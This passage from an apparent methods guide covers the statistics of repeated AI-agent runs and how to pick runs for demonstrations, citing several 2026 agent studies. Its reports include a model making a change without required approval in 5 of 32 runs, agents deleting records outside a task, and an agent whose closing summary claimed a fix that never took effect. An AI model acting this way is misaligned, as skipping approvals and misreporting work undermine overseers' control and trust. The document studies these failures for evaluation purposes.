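The product p(1 − p) is largest when the success rate p is 0.5, and a margin of error of 10 percentage points then requires 96 runs. Halving the margin to 5 points requires four times as many, 384. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a margin of 10 points requires only about 35 runs.

This approximation breaks down when there are few runs or the rate is near 0 or 1. After 16 runs without a failure, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that 16 runs had proved the agent never fails. *evalpower*, a software library for analysing repeated evaluation runs, instead uses the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. For no failures in 16 runs, this gives 0 to 20.6%. Four failures in 16 runs give 7.3% to 52.4%. One failure in four runs is the same observed rate, but gives a much wider interval of 0.6%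 to 80.6%.

### Ruling out a rare failure

A presenter may want to claim that the agent never, or almost never, does something bad. If the true failure rate is q, all n runs are clean with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean runs at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 3%, and after 300 about 1%. The shortcut is too pessimistic for small n. After seven clean runs it gives 43%, while the exact bound is 35%. The exact bound for 16 clean runs is 17%. (It is lower than the 20.6% above because it puts all of the 5% error on one side.)

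In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured how often one clean run gives false reassurance. Nine models worked on 20 tasks in a simulated company, with 8 to 32 runs per task. Software compared the company's database before and after each run to find damage, such as deleted records outside the task. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a Change Advisory Board's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would look clean 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

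Among the models Khurdi used while developing the test, 13 model-task combinations caused damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these combinations looked clean 80% of the time. For three new models, the figure was 57.5%, but only five combinations caused damage. Khurdi had set a minimum of eight in advance, and so reports this result as underpowered. Both figures probably understate the problem, because they exclude combinations that can cause damage but did not in any of their runs.

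The title's claim is stronger than the data support. None of the 20 damaging combinations in the study failed every time, but by the formula above, up to 14% of all such combinations could still do so. That calculation also assumes the cases are independent, but several involve the same task.

### Tolerance intervals and Wilks' formula

Users often care about individual runs rather than averages. They may want to know how long a run could take, how much it could cost or how low it could score. A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show how much individual runs vary. If an agent's scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, 100 runs give a confidence interval of about 58 to 62, but about 84% of individual runs score outside that range.

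A *tolerance interval* is a range that, with stated confidence, contains a stated share of individual runs. Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 how to construct one from ranked observations without assuming the distribution's shape. Each run has a 95% chance of falling outside the worst 5% of the distribution, so the chance that n independent runs all do is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. After 59 runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of future runs would be worse than the worst one seen.

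For the worst of n runs to bound a share γ of the distribution with confidence β, n must satisfy 1 − γ^n ≥ β. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) lists several solutions. At 95% confidence, it takes 29 runs to cover 90% of the distribution and 299 to cover 99%. Covering 99% at 99% confidence takes 459 runs. With 30 runs, the confidence that the worst run bounds 95% of the distribution is only 78%.

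Wilks' formula became common in nuclear engineering in the 1990s, where measurements can take even longer than agent runs. Blatman and colleagues describe one case in which measuring the hydrogen from a single drum of radioactive waste takes more than a month. In another case, they had 21 measurements of radioactivity from a large population of waste objects. The highest was 156.67 becquerels per square centimetre and the second highest was 79.67. They could say with 95% confidence that at most 13.3% of all the objects exceeded the first value and at most 20.7% exceeded the second. They wanted a bound for a threshold of 100, but the formula couldn't give one directly because it works only with observed values.

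An interval from the lowest run to the highest needs more runs, since it has to cover the distribution on both sides. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* reports that 100 runs give 95.3% coverage with 95% confidence. For 95% coverage, 93 runs are enough. At the same confidence, the range of ten runs covers at least about 61% of the distribution. A presenter who writes "runs took between 4 and 11 minutes" after ten runs should therefore expect users to see longer and shorter runs fairly often.

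A limit calculated from the mean and standard deviation, assuming a normal distribution, can be misleading when the data have a long upper tail. When Blatman and colleagues tried this method on simulated data of this kind, with samples of 10 or 30, it underestimated the risk of exceeding a high threshold about 70% of the time. Agents' costs and durations probably have long upper tails too, because some runs get stuck in loops.

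*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) points out that the limits from Wilks' method are often more extreme than necessary, because each limit must be one of the observed values. With 59 runs, the upper limit for 95% of the distribution is the highest run. It is still the highest run with 92 runs, although the actual confidence is then above 99%. The tester can switch to the second highest only at 93 runs.

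Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that someone who repeats the whole procedure may well get a higher limit. They are right, because the worst run in a second set of 59 will be worse than the first set's half the time. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated sets of 59 and calls for a more reliable method. In theory, about 952 of the 1,000 maximums should exceed the true 95% point, so the guarantee holds even though the maximum varies between sets. The objection mainly means that a presenter can call a recording "the worst of 59 runs" but not "the worst case".

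### Forecasting behaviour that never appeared in the test

A service that handles millions of requests will produce behaviour too rare for any of these tests to detect, and much of it will depend on what users ask. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such behaviour from much smaller tests. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's output shows the behaviour, which can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, convert each probability p to a score of −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line estimates the highest probability among many more queries.

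Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But across all the settings for forecasting the riskiest misuse query, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. They also depend on only ten queries, and on future queries resembling the tested ones.

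*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a similar forecast. If a share F of queries have a risk below some threshold, at least one of n queries exceeds it with probability 1 − F^n, which is Wilks' calculation with queries in place of runs. Both methods would be harder to use with agents. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated each probability with little computation from the model's token probabilities for a specific text. A tester who wants the probability that an agent deletes a file after twenty steps would usually have to run the agent many times.

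### Rules for choosing the run

After the runs are done, the presenter still has to choose one, and the rules for choosing differ in what they show. For example, in its twenty runs, the invented support agent made nine correct refunds, handed seven customers to a human and made four wrong refunds.

| Rule | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|
| First run | A correct refund with probability 45%, a handover 35%, a wrong refund 20% |
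| Random run | The same |
| Median number of steps | A wrong refund |
| Medoid | A wrong refund, with the distances described below |
| One run per cluster, with counts | All three, labelled 9, 7 and 4 |

Showing the first run requires no extra runs, and a presenter who commits to this rule in advance can't pick a favourable run. "First" must mean the first complete run of the final configuration, not the first in which the recording worked and the agent performed well. A randomly chosen run is equally likely to show a failure, and the presenter can draw its number in public. Neither rule guarantees that a single clip is typical, but across a series of tasks, first or random runs show failures about as often as users would meet them, whereas runs selected for being central cannot.

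The medoid is the run with the smallest total distance to all the others. Suppose an agent's 20 runs consist of 9 correct refunds, 7 handovers and 4 wrong refunds. Runs in the same group have a distance of 0, wrong refunds are 0.25 from each of the other groups, and correct refunds and handovers are 0.5 apart. The total distance is then 4.5 for a correct refund (7 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25), 5.5 for a handover and 4.0 for a wrong refund. The medoid is a wrong refund, even though this is the agent's rarest behaviour, because it shares some steps with each of the other two. Like the median, the medoid works best when the runs form a single group.

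*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks and compared the order of their tool calls. Similarity between two runs, measured as 1 minus the order-based distance described earlier, averaged 0.87. Depending on the model, ten runs produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences. Several runs of a tool-calling agent may therefore often tie for the medoid, so the presenter needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the earliest. The tied runs may still differ in ways the viewer notices, because the arguments passed to the tools were less similar (0.69) and fewer than 5% of the final answers matched exactly.

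Yagubyan also found that models were correct 90.2% of the time on tasks where similarity between their runs was high and 61.2% of the time where it was low. Because this compares different model–task combinations, it does not show that the most central of ten runs is more likely to be correct than the other nine.

A presenter can check a chosen run by comparing it with new ones. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compares a reference run with new runs on four measures: whether the first actions match, how much the sets of action types overlap, how similar their frequencies are, and how similar their order is. If the chosen run is no closer to the new runs than they are to each other, it is not especially central. Rabanser and colleagues measure variation in cost only among successful runs, so that differences between ways of failing don't affect the result. A presenter who shows the run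 with the median cost should say whether the median includes failed runs.

One run per cluster gives the fullest picture, but someone has to decide how different two runs must be to count as separate kinds. In *Representative Selection in Non Metric Datasets*, Liebman, Chor and Stone (2015) set a maximum distance and look for the smallest set of representatives that puts every item within that distance of at least one of them. They warn that ordinary clustering can do this badly, because it reduces the average distance and may leave some items far from any representative. In their example with 100 points, a standard clustering method needed 77 representatives to cover every point, while 13 well-chosen ones were enough.

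The set of runs may miss some of the agent's behaviour. Ten runs have an 11% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 20% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Rates estimated from the runs are also uncertain. Four wrong refunds in twenty runs are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%.

### The run that agreed most with the others

*Reading Between the Citations* (Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran, 2026) shows how much the rule for selecting a run can matter. The paper presents a system that records how scientific papers discuss each other and uses these records to write reports on a paper's reception. GPT-4o compared the system's reports on ten papers with those of a standard retrieval system, and the researchers repeated the comparison three times. These are runs of an evaluation, not of an agent, but choosing among them raises the same problem.

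One criterion was information density, meaning how much specific technical detail a report contained. Leaving out ties, the new system won 7 to 1 in the first run (p = 0.070), 9 to 1 in the second (p = 0.022) and 7 to 2 in the third (p = 0.180). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if neither system were better, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The main text reports the second run, which was the only significant one, and according to an appendix it was chosen because it agreed most with the other two.

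The appendix gives all three results and an argument for the choice that does not depend on the p-value. But it also describes the rule differently, as choosing the run with the highest internal agreement, meaning the run in which the judge most often gave the same verdict when it compared the same pair of reports again. A judge is likely to be most consistent when one system looks clearly better, so this version of the rule tends to favour runs with strong results. Choosing the run with the median p-value would have selected the first run, whose result was not significant.

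The main text contradicts the appendix. It states that Ding and colleagues combined the three runs "rather than selecting a representative run", and reports 23 wins to 3 (p = 0.0001), although the appendix's counts add up to 23 to 4. Combining the runs uses all the data, but it treats 30 verdicts on ten papers as if they concerned 30 papers, which would inflate the effective sample size, according to the appendix. A safer analysis would average the three verdicts on each paper, then test the ten averages.

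### Matching the conditions to the claim

The run counts above assume that every run uses the configuration the claim is about. If customers will use the agent with a two-dollar budget, runs with a fifty-dollar budget don't show how it will typically behave for them, however many runs the presenter makes. Retries matter just as much, because an agent that succeeds on half its attempts will succeed 88% of the time if the software detects each failure and allows two more attempts. If a person corrected the agent during the demonstration, that help is also part of the configuration, and every run should offer it under the same conditions.

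Each run also has to start from the same state, unaffected by earlier runs. Khurdi loaded a fresh copy of the database before every run. Yagubyan kept the temperature at 1.0, the default for most providers, to measure the agents as people would deploy them. But the tools in that study were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so live tools would probably produce more variation.

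Settings copied from run logs are worth checking, because they may not be the ones the models ran with. In Khurdi's study, the logs showed a limit of 16,384 tokens, but the software never used that value and applied a limit of 4,096 instead.

The presenter can then make a few pilot runs to find broken tools, ambiguous instructions and unclear success criteria. These runs also give a rough idea of the variation. If four of five succeed, the formula for a 10-point margin gives 61 runs, assuming the true rate is 80%. But the exact confidence interval for that rate is 28% to 99%, so planning for 96 runs is safer.

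After the pilot, the presenter fixes the configuration, the number of runs and the selection rule, preferably in a dated document. The number of runs should not depend on their results, unless the presenter uses a stopping rule designed for that purpose, as simulation modellers do. The document should also include a rule for runs that crash. Khurdi counted every run that reached a model, including those that ended in an error. This rule excluded one batch of 16 runs in which the provider rejected every request, but it did not allow a run to be dropped because the agent had done badly.

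Finally, the presenter makes new runs and applies the rule to them. The pilot runs don't count because the presenter has already used them to adjust the configuration. Khurdi applied the same principle to whole models. A new model would no longer have counted as an independent test if anyone had repaired the test software after the model had run on it. Khurdi also downgraded an initially favoured finding because of the criteria fixed in advance.

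### Why tuning until a run looks good is selection

Developers often adjust the prompt, try again, and record the demonstration when the agent succeeds. This is a form of selection, because they would have stopped at any earlier prompt that worked. They may not see it that way, since they ran the final prompt only once. If the changes made no difference, the process is the same as repeating one configuration until it succeeds.

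Unlike best-of-N selection, tuning can improve the agent itself. Suppose one prompt in ten raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, and the other nine do nothing. If a prompt succeeds on its only run, the probability that it is one of the good prompts is 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 36%. Its expected success rate in new runs is therefore 24%, which is better than the original 10%, but the agent will still fail about three times in four on average. Ten new runs with the same prompt would usually be enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 10% one.

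Ding and colleagues' study also shows how easily settings can look different. On a second task, answering 15 questions about the papers, they varied three numerical settings one at a time and made a single run with each value. The system's overall win rate against the standard one ranged from 53% to 79%. They had run the default setting three times, with win rates of 70%, 62% and 60%, and used the 70% run as the reference for the comparison. They kept the default and took the result to mean that the settings made little difference. Someone looking for a demonstration could instead have presented the 79% setting as the result of careful tuning, without knowing whether it would beat the default in new runs.

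## Repeated runs of language-model agents

The formulas for best-of-N selection and for the number of runs needed use a success rate or a standard deviation. Estimating these for a real agent requires running it many times on the same tasks. In 2026, several research groups did this with agents that write code, search documentation, serve simulated customers and operate desktop software.

### Ten sweeps of a coding benchmark

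The largest of these experiments is the one by Bjarnason and colleagues that produced the two Django runs. They used three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized model popular with researchers; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds. One was nano-agent, a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote themselves so that no model could have seen it in training. The other was R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview. They ran each of the six combinations at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend, for a total of twelve configurations.

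Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs across all configurations. A *sweep* is one run of every task in a benchmark. Most papers report the score from a single sweep. The table gives the average share of tasks solved over ten sweeps, and the standard deviation between sweeps in percentage points.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
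|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature. An improvement of 2 or 3 points based on one sweep of each agent may therefore be due to chance.

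Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation, which rose in four of the six cases and stayed the same in the other two. With only ten sweeps per configuration, the increases could be due to chance. DeepSWE-preview also scored lower at temperature 0, by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. A presenter who recorded this model at temperature 0 in the hope of a reproducible demonstration would get a weaker agent whose runs still differ.

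The runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delays the divergence, but runs still typically differ within the first 1% of the trajectory.

Most tasks had the same outcome in every run. When DeepSWE-preview ran five times on each task in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time (its pass^5) and 47.1% of them never. The remaining 37.4% had both successes and failures. This share equals pass@5, the percentage of tasks solved at least once (52.9%), minus pass^5. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the share of tasks with mixed outcomes was 27.1%.

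The paper's introduction and conclusion mistakenly give 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but these two figures, 37.4 and 27.1, are both larger. The results section describes 24.9 points as the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, which Devstral-2 achieved in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, and that description fits the other numbers.

### What selecting the best sweep adds

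If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten sweeps should lie about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and this figure varies by about 0.6 standard deviations between sets of ten. The best sweep of Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym solved 26.4% of the tasks, which is 2.5 points, or 1.8 standard deviations, above the mean of 23.9% and within the expected variation. In three other configurations, the best sweep was 1.0, 1.0 and 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the four average about 1.35.

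The normal distribution is a reasonable model here because each score is an average over 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the scores for normality and found a clear departure in only one of the twelve configurations, although ten scores per configuration are too few to detect small departures. The exception was DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at its recommended temperature. Its worst sweep was 2.6 standard deviations below the mean and its best was only 1.0 above, so reporting only the worst sweep would have distorted the agent's performance more than reporting only the best.

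Selecting the best run of each task has a much larger effect than selecting the best sweep. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solves 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the best of five sweeps should score about 1.7 points higher. Keeping the best of five runs for each task shows successes on 52.9% of the tasks, a gain of 18.5 points. The gain is larger because lucky successes and unlucky failures offset each other within a sweep, while selecting task by task keeps the successes and discards the failures.

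### How many sweeps it takes to compare two agents

Suppose a developer makes n sweeps with each of two agents and compares their average scores. If the scores from single sweeps have a standard deviation of σ, each average has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the developer accepts the difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

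A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only about half the time, because the observed difference is equally likely to fall above or below the true one. For an 80% chance, the true difference δ has to be 0.84 standard errors higher, since a normally distributed value has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This means that δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

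n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

The constant is about 15.7. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a difference of 2 points requires 8.8 sweeps per agent and detecting a difference of 1 point requires 35.3, which round up to the 9 and 36 in their table. Detecting a 1-point difference takes only 8 sweeps per agent at the lowest standard deviation they observed (0.7 points), but 51 at the highest (1.8). With 500 tasks, 36 sweeps of each of two agents add up to 36,000 runs.

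The formula assumes that σ is known. A developer who has to estimate it from the same sweeps needs about 10 sweeps per agent instead of 9. With only one sweep per agent, the developer can't estimate σ from the sweeps and has to use an estimate from earlier experiments.

Even with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, taken from elsewhere, one sweep per agent has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 6 points or more. The scores of two equally good agents would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and an agent that is truly 2 points better would score lower than the other about 17% of the time.

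### Why a stable average can hide unstable tasks

A benchmark score can be steady even when the results on individual tasks are not. If an agent has a success rate of p on a task, the outcome of one run, counted as 0 or 1, has a variance of p(1 − p). The score of a sweep is the average of N such outcomes. If they are independent, its variance is

σ² = [average of p(1 − p) over tasks] / N

If an agent succeeds half the time on each of 500 tasks, its overall score has a standard deviation (σ) of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points. About 95% of its sweeps would score between 45.6% and 54.4%, but nobody could predict the result on any single task. With more tasks, the overall score would vary less between sweeps, but single-task results would be no easier to predict.

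The formula can also be used to estimate how often two runs of the same task disagree. They have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages 2Nσ² across the tasks. For Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, σ is 1.4 points, so two runs of a randomly chosen task would disagree about 20% of the time (2 × 500 × 0.014² ≈ 0.20). This estimate is rough because ten sweeps don't determine σ precisely. If every task had the same success rate of 23.9%, the runs would disagree 36% of the time. The actual rate is lower because the agent reliably fails many of the tasks.

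Extra sweeps also do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. The same agent's success rates differ between tasks with a variance of about 0.084, so a different set of 500 similar tasks would typically change the average by about 1.3 percentage points. Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes part of this uncertainty, because a task that is hard for one agent is often hard for the other.

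*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for coding assistants, shows especially clearly how an average can stay steady while results on individual tasks vary. The benchmark has 16 scenarios, each run with a relaxed simulated user and a mildly rude one, which makes 32 test points. A quality index averages six scores: the share of test points that pass automatic checks, and five ratings by a language model that reviews the trajectories. The researchers ran the model GLM-5.1 through the whole benchmark five times. They chose it because it could complete many scenarios but was inconsistent enough to show the variation.

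The index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. The automatic checks gave a different impression:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test points | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Podivilov and colleagues write that the variance is concentrated in a small set of unstable points, but 16 of the 32 points had mixed outcomes. These counts imply that the pass rate varies between sweeps with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The index shows little of this variation, because the pass rate makes up only a sixth of the index and the ratings vary less.

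A demonstration usually shows one task, so its result isn't averaged over many tasks as a benchmark score is. If a presenter picked one of the 32 test points at random and recorded two runs, one would pass and the other fail about 26% of the time. On the 16 mixed points, this would happen about half the time. The presenter can't tell from the index which kind of point they have picked, but they can find out by repeating the task. Ten runs of one task take less compute than running the whole benchmark once.

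The same study also shows that a model's score can depend heavily on where it is hosted. The five sweeps used a copy of GLM-5.1 on the researchers' own machines. A single sweep through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to outside providers, scored 60.6, about seven standard deviations below the average of the five. Run-to-run variation is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. A recording made on one host may therefore not represent what a customer gets from another, even if the model has the same name.

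### Consistency of outcome, actions and cost

Two runs can both succeed and still differ in what the agent did and what it cost. Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency of outcomes, actions and costs for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, running code or reading files, and 26 airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, after dropping 24 others in which earlier work had found errors.

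They scored each kind of consistency from 0 to 1. For outcomes, they used the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, as described earlier. The other formulas are:

consistency of action types = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between two runs

consistency of action order = 1 − average edit distance between two runs

cost consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation / mean)

The two action measures average over all pairs of runs of the same task. The cost measure uses the ratio of standard deviation to mean for each resource, such as money, time or calls to the model, averaged across resources. If the standard deviation is half the mean, cost consistency is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. An overall consistency score weights outcomes, actions and cost equally, so each of the two action measures counts for a sixth.

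The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares how often each type of action occurs. If action i makes up a share P_i of the first run and Q_i of the second, and M_i is the average of the two shares, the divergence is

½ Σ P_i log₂(P_i / M_i) + ½ Σ Q_i log₂(Q_i / M_i)

The divergence is 0 if both runs have the same share of each action type and 1 if they have no action types in common. Suppose one run is *search, search, edit, test* and another is *search, edit, test, test*. Their divergence is 0.06, so they score 0.94 for action types. Turning one run into the other takes two changes across four actions, so they score 0.50 for order.

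The agents were more consistent in which types of action they took than in the order in which they took them. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and trace it to unstable planning. But these two measures could not have produced the opposite result. Every extra action of one type in the longer run takes at least one edit, so the edit distance between two runs is never smaller than the divergence, and only the size of the gap is evidence about the agents.

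Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones were not dependably better across both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to changes and the agents' ability to predict their own failures, rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA. Costs varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA, and for most models were less predictable on harder questions.

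Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. The formula for outcome consistency may be another reason, since a model that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score. High outcome consistency is a good sign only when the success rate is also high.

The score is also somewhat too high when there are few runs. A task on which the agent succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and such a task scores 0.2 on average. A corrected estimate is (K · C − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs and C is the outcome consistency. For the 32 test points in *AgentLens*, the original formula gives 0.59 and the corrected one gives 0.49.

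Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring consistency separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be consistent anyway. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from that. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with an average success rate of a scores at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.81 when a is 95% but only 0.04 when a is 60%. An agent that averages 60% could therefore be anything from almost completely consistent on each task to almost completely unpredictable, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

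### Where a search agent's runs diverge

Consistency scores measure how much runs differ, but not where they begin to differ. Gupta and colleagues traced this for their documentation agent using their 739 questions, each with one known page that contained the answer. The agent found this page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions and in all ten runs for 50.9%, so for 18.5% of the questions it found the page in some runs but not others.

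The table breaks down the pairs of runs whose answers differed in substance by the first step at which the agent acted differently.

| First difference | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches: their number, type or wording | 43.9% |
| Final text only, after the same steps | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| Extra steps or rounds of searching in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
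| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single difference was the number of parallel searches in the first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. One possible remedy, which Gupta and colleagues did not test, is for the software to set a fixed number of searches for each question instead of letting the model decide. This might help less than the table suggests, because the first difference between two runs is not necessarily what changed the answer.

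Fixing the searches would still leave some variation. In 185 of the pairs, the agent took the same steps in both runs but made directly contradictory claims. A presenter who chooses a run by its sequence of actions, for instance by finding the medoid, would treat two such runs as identical. If the answer matters to the viewer, the presenter also has to compare the answers.

Finding the known page is an imperfect measure of success, because the agent may misread that page or answer correctly from another one. Gupta and colleagues also compared the agent with a simpler system that searches once and then answers. The two systems found the known page about equally often. According to a language-model judge, the agent's answers covered more of what the questions asked (97.0% against 74.4%), but the retrieved documents supported a smaller share of its claims (82.9% against 95.7%). The researchers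 did not check the judge against human ratings.

### Agents that operate a computer

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested several on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications. Agent S3, using GPT-5, attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks (pass@10) and every time on about 36% (pass^10). Its outcomes were mixed on about 42%, and it failed the remaining 22% or so every time. A presenter who chose a successful run where one existed could have shown genuine successes on more than twice as many tasks as the agent completed every time.

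To look for causes of the variation, the researchers also ran three agents on each task three times under the original conditions and three times with clearer instructions. To test the effect of cosmetic changes to the environment, they combined the first original run with two runs in altered environments. The table gives the success rate of a single run, followed by the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

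| Agent's model | Original | Cosmetic changes | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6%, 45.4% | 56.1%, 41.6% | 68.1%, 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2%, 61.2% | 67.5%, 55.7% | 73.1%, 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8%, 35.7% | 51.6%, 35.5% | 55.5%, 38.2% |

The cosmetic changes did not affect how anything worked, but they clearly reduced the number of tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded every time. The drop for GPT-5 could be chance, and the number for Kimi 2.5 hardly changed.

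Clearer instructions helped more. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used each task's grading program to rewrite the instruction so that it stated what would be checked. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded as consistently with one attempt at the clarified task as with the original instruction and up to five retries after a failure. Kimi 2.5 gained more from the retries. Some of an agent's apparent randomness is therefore a choice between reasonable readings of a vague request. A presenter who has refined the instruction will get more consistent runs than a customer who types the first version that comes to mind.

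To test the effect of the models' own randomness, the researchers ran three smaller models at temperature 0 with software that removes the effect of batch size. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. None of the models became fully consistent. OpenCUA, for example, had a single-run success rate of 25.9% but succeeded in all three runs on only 18.0% of tasks. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop, where a window may open slightly earlier or later and change the image the model receives.

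Making the agent follow the same written plan in every run did not solve the problem either. It reversed most of the decline that temperature 0 had caused in the Qwen model's results, but it improved OpenCUA's only slightly more and removed part of UI-TARS-1.5's gain.

### Large swings on long tasks

Office work often takes longer than the tasks in OSWorld. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 106 tasks in 23 real business applications, such as accounting, ticketing and customer-management systems, and most take more than 100 steps. An agent gets partial credit for each checkpoint it passes, such as an invoice with the right amount, but completes the task only if it passes them all.

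In three runs of a task that involved processing an expense claim across three applications, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. On a staff grievance task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679. Shi and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so swings of this size may be unusual. For the four models they ran repeatedly, the best of three runs scored about 8 points higher on average than a single run across the whole benchmark.

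Later steps in a long task often depend on earlier ones, which helps explain such swings. On a third task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a company as a customer in the accounting software, but it created an individual customer with the company's name attached. The checkpoint for the customer was worth only 1 point out of 33, but the invoices, the payment and the balance all depended on it, so the run lost 10 points because of the mistake. When one early action affects this much of the score, scores tend to cluster around a few values, as they did for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Its three runs averaged 0.53, but none scored close to that. For such a task, the normal distribution is a poor guide to the best score from several runs.

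How consistent runs on a long task look also depends on how success is measured. No model completed more than 3.8% of the tasks in full. If only full completion counts, an agent that scores 0.80 and one that scores 0.10 have both failed, and most models look extremely consistent. Full completion is rare because each task has many checkpoints. An agent that passes each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently, passes twelve in a row only 54% of the time. A presenter could therefore show a run that gets four-fifths of the way through a task without viewers learning that the agent almost never finishes one.

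The agent's own summary may mislead the viewer further. On the expense claim, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March, and decided to correct it. It never checked whether the correction had worked. Its closing message gave the date as 20 March, but the database still had the wrong date. Someone who watched only the end of this recording would have counted a failed run as a success.

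### Longer tasks, changing environments and newer models

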